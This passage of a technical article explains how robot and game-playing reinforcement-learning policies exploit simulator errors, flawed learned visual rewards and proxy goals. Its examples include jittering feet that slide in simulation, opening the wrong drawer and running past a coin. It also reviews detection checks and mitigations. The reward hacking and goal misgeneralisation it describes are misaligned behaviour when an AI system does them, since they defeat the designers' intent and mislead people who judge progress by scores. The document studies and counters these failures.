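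$$r_t = (\mathbf{p}_t - \mathbf{p}_{t-1}) \cdot \mathbf{u}_t,$$

where $\mathbf{p}_t$ is its position and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is a unit vector in that direction. This reward leaves little room for misunderstanding, since the robot has to travel to earn it.

In earlier experiments, some policies earned high returns by jittering the robot's feet. They switched the motor commands rapidly between extremes, which made the simulated robot slide forward. The same movements did not carry the physical robot forward. Even a small error in the simulated contact could cause this sliding. If each reversal wrongly moved the body 5 millimetres, 20 reversals a second would move it 10 centimetres a second, not far below the 13 centimetres a second of the slowest simulated walking policy the team later tested.

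Lupu and colleagues removed the effect by changing two MuJoCo settings that control how soft and how strongly damped contacts are, and by slowing the simulated motors' overly aggressive response. They checked the result by sending fast commands to the simulated robot and watching whether it slid along the ground. This check needs no trained policy, so engineers can run it before training. It also helps show how soft the simulated contact should be, which the team couldn't determine from the floor's friction coefficient. They had measured that coefficient by tilting a plate of the same material.

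The team then trained 2,304 policies in the simulator and tried ten of them on the robot for ten minutes each. All ten walked in the right direction, but the best one in simulation was the sixth best on the robot. Some policies may still have gained speed from smaller simulator errors, although ordinary differences between simulation and hardware could also explain the change in ranking. The evidence for the original exploit is a video and a short description. Lupu and colleagues don't report how many policies jittered or how much reward they earned.

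### A simulator trained on recordings without a fall

A learned simulator can contain serious errors even though nobody has written a faulty equation. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines the Robotic World Model (RWM), a neural network that predicts the next state of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D from the last 32 states and commands. A second network predicts foot contacts and whether the run has ended in a fall. Singh rebuilt RWM and trained it on the data its developers had released, 200 seconds of simulated trotting in which the robot never falls.

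Singh then trained walking policies entirely inside the rebuilt models and tested them in a separate physics simulator, a hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot. Three policies trained in these models had imagined returns between 3.79 and 5.13, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the developers' released version of RWM. In MuJoCo, the policy with the lowest imagined return fell in 10% of episodes, while the other three fell in all 80.

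The rebuilt models almost never predicted those falls. At most one of 512 imagined episodes (0.2%) ended in a fall. When Singh gave the models the true motion leading up to a real fall, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in no more than 12% of cases. The policy therefore received almost no penalty in training for movements that would topple the robot in MuJoCo. Singh calls this model exploitation, because training finds the region where the simulator's errors favour the policy.

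The missing falls can't be the whole explanation, however. Singh tested the released model on eight falls by the policy trained in it, and it predicted none of them, yet that policy could usually walk. One difference is that the failed policies strayed further from the training data. Singh found that their states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the data as those of the developers' own walking policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released model. Some of the failures may also reflect a lack of relevant data, since only 12.8% of the speeds and turning rates requested during policy training were close to any in the recordings.

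Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem, because the rebuilt models predicted held-out recordings well. In another experiment, Singh made 18 versions of the released model by training it a little further on data from the MuJoCo robot. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 still produced policies that failed to walk. Running the developers' policy inside each model and checking how well it followed its commands was more informative, although a team building its first simulator may not have a trusted policy to run.

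Singh worked alone on the audit, mostly on a 2017 laptop, and covered one robot with one gait on flat ground. The recordings were simulated, and no test used a physical robot. The recordings also came from a different simulator than the MuJoCo model, but the developers' policy fell in only one of 80 episodes in MuJoCo, so the task was clearly possible there. No independent group has reproduced the results.

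### Which exploits survive transfer?

In both of these 2026 cases, researchers discovered the exploit when they ran the policy under different physics. As a plausible rule of thumb, exploits of the simulator's physics tend to stop working when the policy is transferred, while exploits of the reward can persist.

With the half-metre bonus, the cart collects a return of 100 by parking beside its simulated dock. Standing still requires no unusual physics, so the physical cart would also collect about 100 if the same reward code scored it. The performance gap is therefore close to zero, even though the battery runs flat. The gap is large for the jittering Open Ant because its return comes from movement that a real floor doesn't produce.

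The evidence is stronger for the physics half of the rule. The jitter failed on hardware, and the ANYmal policies failed in a more realistic simulator. For reward exploits, the closest robot evidence also comes from Singh, who compressed the released model in eight ways and trained two policies in each version. In the two most damaged versions, the policies learned to stand still and ignore every command. When Singh scored all the policies in MuJoCo with the original reward, these two versions ranked third and fourth of nine. Standing still therefore continued to earn a relatively high reward under different physics, although this was in a second simulator and not on a robot. Singh then introduced a walking score, on which standing still gets 0.069 and the developers' policy gets 0.942.

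Reward errors can also occur on hardware. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolved electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers' oscillators instead of generating its own oscillation. This is not a case of transfer, because the circuit never moved from a simulator to the real world.

There are exceptions in both directions. If a simulator error only inflates the score of a policy that does the task anyway, nothing obvious goes wrong on the robot. A reward exploit that needs precise timing, like the boat's, could fail on a machine with slow motors. A failure at transfer also doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting anything. The cart that skids on a wet floor relied on a simulator error too, but it was braking sensibly for the floor it had trained on. Watching the simulated run usually shows whether a policy was exploiting an error, because behavior like sliding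 forward on jittering feet looks wrong even in the simulator.

Testing a policy in the real world can therefore reveal errors in the simulated physics, but it is unlikely to reveal errors in the reward. To catch those, engineers need to record the intended outcome directly, such as whether the cart's battery charged.

| Symptom | Likely error | First question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect scores very early in training | Physics or arithmetic | Are any forces or speeds zero, negative or impossibly large? |
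| Rapid alternating commands, with fast motion only in simulation | Contact or motor model | Does the simulated robot also move when a script sends the same commands? |
| High return in simulation and on hardware, but the task isn't done | Reward | Which reward term supplies most of the return? |
| Almost no failures in simulation and many in other physics | Simulator, often a learned one | Can the simulator predict a recorded failure? |
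| The machine stands still and never fails | Reward, or penalties that are too large | How much does a run score if the machine does nothing? |
| Runs become shorter as training continues | Termination rule or penalty | Does ending the run score higher than continuing? |
| Return rises while the intended outcome gets worse | Reward | At which checkpoint did they separate, and what changed in the behaviour? |

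### Limiting exploits that nobody has found yet

Once engineers know which error a policy exploits, they can correct the reward or the physics. For simulator errors, Lupu and colleagues also mention domain randomisation, since a trick that depends on one exact contact setting gets less reward when that setting varies. A team can also train on the robot itself, as Lupu and colleagues did in about an hour. This avoids simulator errors but does not fix errors in the reward.

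**Termination rules** end a run when something goes wrong, so that the policy can't continue to collect reward. They are simple, but they may only shrink an exploit. Suppose the engineers end the run if the cart has been beside its dock for ten seconds without docking. At ten steps a second, waiting until the limit earns

$$\frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 63$$

points, still far more than the 10 for docking. The limit would have to be about one second before docking at once scored higher, and that would also cut off many honest attempts. In a learned simulator, the rule also depends on the model recognising failure. The rebuilt RWM models could end a run after a predicted fall, but they almost never predicted one.

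**Penalties for leaving known data** are meant to keep a policy where a learned simulator is reliable. RWM-U, the follow-up to RWM, makes five predictions of each step and subtracts their disagreement $u$ from the reward:

$$\tilde{r} = r - \lambda u.$$

Singh found that this disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but greatly underestimated their size. To cover 68% of outcomes, as a well-calibrated estimate should, it had to be multiplied by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps. Because this factor grows during the run, no single weight $\lambda$ can correct the underestimate at every step.

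The penalty can also create a new exploit. If each step of walking adds 0.02 to the reward and the penalty subtracts 0.05, every extra step lowers the total by 0.03, so the best policy ends the run immediately. Something like this happened in a model that Singh trained from scratch on 6 million steps of data. Its predictions disagreed with one another more than the released model's did, and as policy training went on, imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to one. Singh attributes the problem partly to mistakes in how the model was scaled and trained. The result is a good reason not to copy a penalty weight from one model to another, but it doesn't rule out such penalties. Singh notes that RWM-U's developers transferred policies trained with the penalty to hardware.

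**Limits on drift from a trusted policy** penalise behaviour that differs from a policy people have already checked:

$$J_P(\pi) - \lambda\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{trusted}}).$$

Here $D$ measures how differently the two policies behave. The method works if exploits are much further from the trusted policy than genuine improvements are. Suppose the trusted policy gets a reward of 5, an improved one gets 8 at a distance of 4, and an exploit gets 20 at a distance of 40. Any $\lambda$ between about 0.33 and 0.75 then ranks the improved policy first. If the exploit is at a distance of only 5, no value of $\lambda$ works, because the exploit still ranks first when $\lambda$ is below 0.75, and the trusted policy ranks above the improved one when $\lambda$ is larger.

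Opryshko and colleagues looked for a workable weight $\lambda$ in their four grid games, with ten training runs of each. They never found one in one game, and in another they found one for between 40% and 100% of the runs, depending on how they measured distance and added randomness to the policies. These are toy problems chosen to test a competing method, so the percentages are weak evidence about robots, but the results show that a safe weight may not exist.

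Pan and colleagues tried to detect problematic policies by measuring each policy's distance from a trusted one. They scored how well each detector distinguished problematic policies from acceptable ones, on a scale where 50% is chance. The best score was 88.9%, but every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

**Modification-considering learning**, the method of Opryshko and colleagues, screens individual experiences before the policy can learn from them. It begins with data that contains no exploits, and uses it to train a model of the reward and an estimate of future returns. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, the program makes two copies of the learner. It trains one with the new experience and one without it, for the same number of updates. It then runs both resulting policies and scores them with the current estimates. It keeps the experience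 only if

$$\hat{J}(\pi_{\text{with}}) \ge \hat{J}(\pi_{\text{without}}).$$

In one test, a simulated arm had to reach a target, but a hidden button gave a bonus of 50 points if the arm stayed in a small area for 15 frames. A policy that learns from this bonus keeps the arm at the button. The reward model, trained on data without the bonus, gives that policy a low score, and the program discards the experience.

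If the estimates are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, accepting an experience can make the forecast policy at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than rejecting it would. Nobody can guarantee in advance that $\varepsilon$ will be small, but in all seven tasks the method performed about as well as an algorithm trained on the true reward. Training on the three robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Freezing the initial reward model, with no screening, did equally well in five of the seven tasks, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from starting with clean data.

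Getting that data can be difficult. For the grid games, Opryshko and colleagues collected it in versions without the loophole, which requires knowing where the loophole is. For the robot tasks, random movement was enough because it rarely triggered the planted bonuses.

The method also can't reject behaviour that its reward model rates highly. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss the CoastRunners exploit if the model had learned that hitting targets earns points. It would probably also accept the Open Ant's jitter, because the simulator recorded the jitter as forward movement, which is what the reward was for.

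## When a learned visual reward teaches the wrong task

Most of the rewards described so far are short programs that read numbers from the simulator, such as a cart's distance from its dock. A robot arm in a kitchen has only its cameras and joint sensors, and writing a separate reward for every instruction would be slow even in simulation. Traditionally, a person would watch and score every attempt instead. Engineers increasingly use a *vision-language model*, a neural network that takes images and text as input. The model receives the instruction and video frames of the robot, and its score becomes the reward.

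Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two such models to score a finished attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Robot recordings mostly show successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting some videos short and pairing others with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot.

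Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used more than a million recordings covering 21 kinds of robot. For each frame, their model predicts how far the task has progressed and the probability that it is complete. Its training includes pairs of videos with different instructions, which teach it to give zero progress to a robot doing the wrong task.

### The two usual checks

Before trusting a reward model, a team normally checks that it separates successes from failures, then checks during training that the policy succeeds more often. Decent evidence supports both checks. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the success of policies trained with it. When a real robot arm was trained to move a toy monkey, the larger RoboReward model raised its success rate from 5% to 50%, compared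 with 75% when a person gave the rewards.

Liang and colleagues trained a real robot arm to take a bowl out of a crowded dish rack. With Robometer's rewards, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% in about 40 minutes of robot time. With the smaller RoboReward model, it rose to 55%. During training, Robometer marked 18 attempts as successful, and all of them were. RoboReward marked 51, but 45 of those were failures, often ones where the robot had moved some other object. A team watching only the success rate would have thought RoboReward was working, because the rate still more than doubled.

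### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found that Robometer can cause the same problem, and that both checks can miss it. Their simulated arm is instructed to open the middle drawer of a three-drawer cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A run succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. It is a *wrong-object failure* if the middle drawer falls short of that and the upper one opens more than 20 millimetres further. These measurements come from the simulator's state, which the reward model does not receive.

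The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. In 512 test runs, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and had a wrong-object failure 14.1% of the time. Luo and colleagues trained it for another 5,040 simulated runs, using Robometer's final success probability as the reward, and repeated this with five random seeds. Both rates rose in all five policies, with success up by an average of 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9.

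A control experiment rewarded the policy for how far the middle drawer had actually opened and kept everything else the same. Success rose by 13.9 points, and wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The extra wrong-object failures seen with the learned visual reward therefore came from that reward.

Some successful runs also opened the upper drawer. If those runs are included, the share that opened that drawer rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and 5.0 with the control reward.

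The larger RoboReward model had a similar effect, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6. Before training, it gave wrong-object failures an average score equivalent to 4.8 out of 5, the same as for successes. By its scoring guide, a run that opens only the wrong drawer should get a 1.

Luo and colleagues also tried the training recipe from *Robometer*, which rewards progress throughout a run and treats the task as complete once the success probability exceeds 0.6. Wrong-object failures still rose by 11.1 points. Robometer had made no such errors with the bowl, but in a separate set of runs with a cabinet of similar drawers, 89% of wrong-object failures passed the 0.6 threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

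The behaviour transferred to a physical robot when Luo and colleagues ran the policies, without further training, on a Franka Research 3 arm in front of a matching cabinet. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% with the Robometer policies and 10.0% with the control policies. Success rates, in the same order, were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%. With 120 trials per group, the gap in wrong-object failures between the Robometer and control policies could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25 points. This is better evidence that reward exploits survive transfer than Singh's motionless robots, which were tested only in simulation.

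### Why both outcomes grow

Suppose training penalises drift from a trusted policy, as in the previous section, and the trusted policy is the starting one, $\pi_0$. The new policy $\pi$ then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))$ over the new policy's runs $\tau$. A lower temperature $\beta$ reduces the penalty and lets the policy move further from $\pi_0$.

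If training could set the probability of every run separately, then at the maximum each run would satisfy

$$r(\tau) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} + 1\right) - \mu = 0,$$

where $\mu$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for $\pi(\tau)$ gives

$$\pi(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all runs. Training multiplies each run's original probability by the exponential of its reward and then rescales. A run becomes more common if its multiplier is larger than the average one.

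The table applies this to the drawer task, using the real starting shares, invented scores and a temperature of 0.5. For simplicity, every run in a group gets the same score.

| Outcome | Share before | Score $r$ | $e^{r/0.5}$ | Share × multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.571 | 27.9% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.58 | 3.19 | 0.450 | 22.0% |
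| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.025 | 50.1% |

The products add up to 2.046, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Wrong-object failures grow by 7.9 points even though they score lower than successes. They only need to beat the average run, which scores 0.32 because most runs are failures that achieve very little. In general, for a small amount of training, the growth rate of an outcome $c$ is the difference between its mean score and the overall mean:

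$$\left.\frac{d \ln p(c)}{d(1/\beta)}\right|_{1/\beta = 0} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r].$$

Training harder doesn't quickly fix this. At a temperature of 0.05, the same scores give about 64% successes and 35% wrong-object failures. A better starting policy would help more. If 90% of its runs succeeded and 5% were wrong-object failures, the average score would be almost 0.58, and wrong-object failures would stay at about 5%.

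The researchers saw this pattern when they trained from a second starting policy and compared the same test runs before and after training. Across five trained policies, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

Given Robometer's actual scores for the first starting policy, the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight training runs, including three repeats. The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size because it only accounts for changes in how often existing behaviours occur, while real training also creates new ones.

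If wrong-object failures get the highest scores, strong optimisation eventually replaces successes with them. This happened in some experiments with a policy that could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random input. In one, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A team tracking only successes would notice that drop, but would probably miss the milder case in which successes and wrong-object failures both rise.

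### How an accurate-looking score hides the problem

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common measure of how well a reward model separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's runs was 0.850, which looks good.

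That figure combines two comparisons. Let $S$ be the successes, $W$ the wrong-object failures and $N$ the other failures. Then

$$A_{S,\text{all failures}} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda) A_{S,N}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{|W|}{|W| + |N|}.$$

The starting policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so $\lambda$ is about 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 against the other failures but only 0.539 against the wrong-object failures:

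$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

Reporting the two comparisons separately would help, but it would not be enough. In the worked example, every success scores higher than every wrong-object failure, giving an AUROC of 1 between the two groups, yet wrong-object failures still become more common. Whether they do depends on how they score relative to the runs they can replace.

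To find out what Robometer was responding to, Luo and colleagues rescored stored runs with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02 for every type of outcome. With "open the top drawer", runs that had opened the middle drawer still scored 0.75, while the wrong-object failures, which had opened the top drawer, scored 0.60. Robometer's scores evidently reflected the instruction to open a drawer, but not which drawer to open.

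Robometer's training included videos with the wrong instruction. In tests by Liang and colleagues, when it had to choose between videos of two different tasks, it picked the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. But two different tasks usually differ in much more than the position of a drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder examples, in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

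### Predicting which cube the robot will stack

Luo and colleagues tested the explanation more strongly by using it to predict the result of training on a second simulated task. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, was either blue or almost the same red.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, and the relevant comparison was between the two. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one particular position, whichever cube it was. When the near-red decoy was in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. As the researchers predicted, decoy stacks increased, from 20% to 69% of runs. With a reward for actually stacking the target, decoy stacks disappeared.

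The researchers predicted that decoy stacks would not increase when the two cubes swapped places, or when training mixed near-red and blue decoys in the original placement. Decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero in both cases, and success reached 88% with the swapped cubes and 84% with the mixed decoys.

The swapped case shows why the choice of comparison matters. Decoy stacks had an average score of 0.52, well above the overall average of 0.34, so the rule from the drawer task would have predicted an increase. But the policy was choosing between decoy stacks and target stacks, which averaged 0.73, and it chose the target stacks. An engineer therefore has to know something about how the policy chooses before applying the formula.

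The success check might have caught the large increase in decoy stacks. In a control that gave Robometer a second rendering of the same final scenes, two of three policies ended with one success in 128 runs, down from 24. The stacking experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but the drawer experiment is the clearer example of rising success hiding a failure.

### A check before training

The prediction needs only the starting policy's runs, so a team can use it to test a reward model before training:

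1. Run the starting policy on a fixed set of test scenes.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the runs they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 runs for this check, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels from its record of object positions, and a person can label videos from a physical robot. When the researchers scored videos of the starting policy on the Franka arm, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all trials, so the check also gave a warning on real images.

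For the warehouse cart, the equivalent would be to collect runs in which it docks at the wrong bay. If a visual reward scores those runs above average, the team should expect more wrong dockings after training, even if correct dockings also increase.

### Putting the other objects back

Once a reward fails the check, training more gently only slows the rise in wrong-object failures. In the drawer experiments, these failures grew steadily as the policy moved further from its starting point. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the ranking worse, because Robometer gave successes a high score for both.

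The researchers fix this by changing the images given to Robometer. After each simulated run, the program returns to the stored state for each of the eight frames, moves every object that the instruction does not name back to its starting position, and renders the frame again. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer as it was at the start, so the run no longer looks like a success.

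This worked in both tasks. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as with the control reward. In the stacking placement where Robometer had caused the increase, decoy stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka arm, the repaired policies succeeded in 18.3% of trials and had wrong-object failures in 10.8%. Rendering the frames again without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

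The table gives the check's results for most of the training experiments. "Comparison score" is the average over all runs for the drawer task and over target stacks for the stacking task. The researchers made the prediction in the first row after training and the others before it.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Predicted increase? | Wrong-object rate, before and after |
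|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, larger RoboReward model | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's own recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer with objects reset | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in the favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in the favoured position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
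| Stacking, decoy in the favoured position, objects reset | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

A simpler repair gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, but it reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The starting policy had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule removed the reward for nearly all of them.

Resetting the objects requires a simulator that stores the position of everything in the scene, so a team training directly on a physical robot can't use this repair. A team with such a simulator could often write a rule for success instead, and the control reward did just as well on the drawer task. The repair is more attractive for a robot that has to learn many instructions, because someone only has to list the objects each instruction names. But if the robot knocks over a glass that the instruction doesn't mention,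 the program stands the glass up again before scoring the run, so the reward needs a separate penalty for such damage, which could matter outside the laboratory.

The evidence covers two simulated tasks, both with an obvious wrong object within reach, and the hardware trials used only the drawer. The check works only if somebody thinks of the wrong outcome and labels it. Putting the other objects back does not help with failures that the frames don't show, such as the care robot pressing too hard while scratching an itch. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces or grasp stability, and that they did not train it to recognise dangerous states.

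## When the reward is right and the policy still learns the wrong goal

The drawer policies went wrong because a reward model gave high scores to the wrong outcome. A policy can also learn the wrong goal from rewards that are always correct, as the cart did when it followed the lamp. Researchers have studied this failure mostly in video games, where they can move one object without changing anything else.

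### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the character starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting it. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train a policy on randomly generated levels, but always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random positions, the policy generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

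The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer, and higher percentages reduced it further.

The same team trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained it with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large. So an agent can learn a proxy goal even when it doesn't perfectly match the intended one during training.

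In another maze, the mouse was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests. The training reward fit "find the line" and "find the yellow thing" equally well, so whether the mouse made a mistake depends on which goal the designers meant.

A proxy can also be a useful step towards the real goal. In the game Keys and Chests, the policy earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the policy still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

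The proxy a policy has learned can be hard to identify. The CoinRun policy might have learned to head right or to head for the end wall. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the character stood against the end wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers let the character pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. The policy and its critic had learned different proxies from the same correct rewards.

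### When the policy's own success changes the scene

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a policy from another project, which was trained to visit coloured spheres in the correct order in a simulated 3D world. The order changed from run to run, and a bot demonstrated it during training. The policy learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the policy followed that one too and was penalised repeatedly, even though its inputs included the rewards it had received. It would have scored higher by acting at random or doing nothing.

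They also trained a policy on a small grid where apples earn points and collisions with monsters lose them. Shields earn nothing, but a shielded character destroys any monster that hits it. Training runs lasted only 25 steps, so monsters were nearly always around and shields were worth collecting. In test runs of 200 steps, the policy destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A policy trained on 100-step runs behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step runs.

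The monster-free scenes arose because the policy was good at its task. This is a particular concern for robots trained in thousands of short parallel runs. For example, if every run ends when the cart docks, the training data contain nothing about what the cart should do with a full battery.

### Why training can settle for the proxy

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analysed the problem mathematically. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in scene $\theta$ under the intended goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The policy's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best achievable return in that scene:

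$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

In a *non-distinguishing* scene, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. In a *distinguishing* scene, some policy that is best for the proxy goal has regret greater than a constant $C$. A share $\alpha$ of the training scenes and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment scenes are distinguishing. The danger is greatest when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

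The first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mix of scenes. Real training is imperfect, so the theorem requires only that the final policy's average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy that meets this standard pursues the proxy in deployment and falls short of the best possible return there by more than $\beta C$.

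Suppose that one training scene in 200 separates the cart's dock from the lamp, so $\alpha = 0.005$. A cart that always drives to the lamp loses nothing in the other 199 scenes and at most 1 in the distinguishing one. Its average loss in training is therefore at most

$$0.995 \times 0 + 0.005 \times 1 = 0.005.$$

A training run that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may settle on this cart. Now suppose that 90% of the scenes in the real warehouse are distinguishing and the cart loses more than 0.8 in each. Its average shortfall there exceeds

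$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72.$$

The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is, because it includes no assumptions about which solutions a neural network tends to find. Better optimisation could rule this cart out. If it loses more than 0.8 in every distinguishing scene, its average loss in training is above $0.005 \times 0.8 = 0.004$, so a run that ended within 0.004 of the optimum could not have produced it. But a team could easily mistake such a small difference for noise.

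The second theorem is about a different objective, *minimax expected regret*. An adversary chooses the mix of scenes $\Lambda$ in which the policy does worst compared with what is achievable, and training looks for the policy that minimises this worst case:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\left[ G(\pi;\theta) \right].$$

Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of this objective also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, however rare the distinguishing scenes were in the original mix. In the basic version of the theorem, the policy can observe which scene it is in, so an ideal policy would have no regret in any scene, and the best value is 0. A policy within 0.01 of that value has an average regret of at most 0.01 under any mix of scenes, including the one in the warehouse. The lamp-seeking cart is not within 0.01 of the best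 value, because its regret would exceed 0.8 if the adversary showed it only distinguishing scenes.

An adversary that selected scenes for low return instead of high regret could waste training time on impossible ones. If a wall surrounds the dock, every cart scores 0, which is the lowest possible return, but the regret is also 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on the lowest-return scenes can still produce the wrong goal when some scenes offer little reward to any policy.

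The guarantee weakens if the policy can't observe everything relevant about the scene, or if the adversary doesn't find the worst mix. It also covers only scenes that the simulator can generate. If the simulator stores the dock and lamp as one object, for example, the adversary can't separate them. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the reward is correct in all of these scenes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a reward is less reliable in scenes its designer never considered, so this assumption may fail in the rare scenes that matter.

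### Finding the scenes that tell the goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three grid games. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. The researchers varied the share of training scenes that distinguished the goals, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and tested the policies on scenes made to distinguish them.

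With domain randomisation, which here means drawing scenes from a fixed mix, policies in the corner and key games pursued the proxy until about 10% of training scenes were distinguishing. The dish game needed about 1%, and training for much longer helped only slightly there. CoinRun needed no more than 2%. The required share depends on the task, so an engineer can't assume that a percentage that is safe for one task will be safe for another.

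Regret-based methods change the mix of scenes during training. One of them, prioritised level replay, alternates between estimating the policy's regret in newly drawn scenes and training the policy on a store of the scenes with the highest regret. In the cart example, 2,000 random scenes would contain about ten distinguishing ones. If the cart did nearly perfectly everywhere else, a store of the 20 highest-regret scenes would include all ten, and their share of training would rise from 0.5% to 50%. Driving to the lamp would then lower the cart's average reward in training by at least 0.4, so training would be much more likely to correct this behaviour.

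Another method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored scenes and keeps the new versions if their regret is high. When only 1% of the original scenes in the corner game were distinguishing, every regret-based method trained the mouse to reach the cheese, while domain randomisation failed.

To estimate regret, these methods need the best achievable return, which a program can calculate for a small maze but usually not for a robot. A common substitute is the highest return the policy has ever achieved in the scene, but this can fail badly when the policy has never done well there. Suppose the best possible return in a distinguishing scene is 0.9, but the policy has always wasted time on keys and scored 0.3. The estimated regret is $0.3 - 0.3 = 0$, although the true regret is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$. In an ordinary scene where the policy averages 0.6 and has scored at most 0.8, the estimate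 is 0.2. The program would keep the ordinary scene and drop the one that could have corrected the policy.

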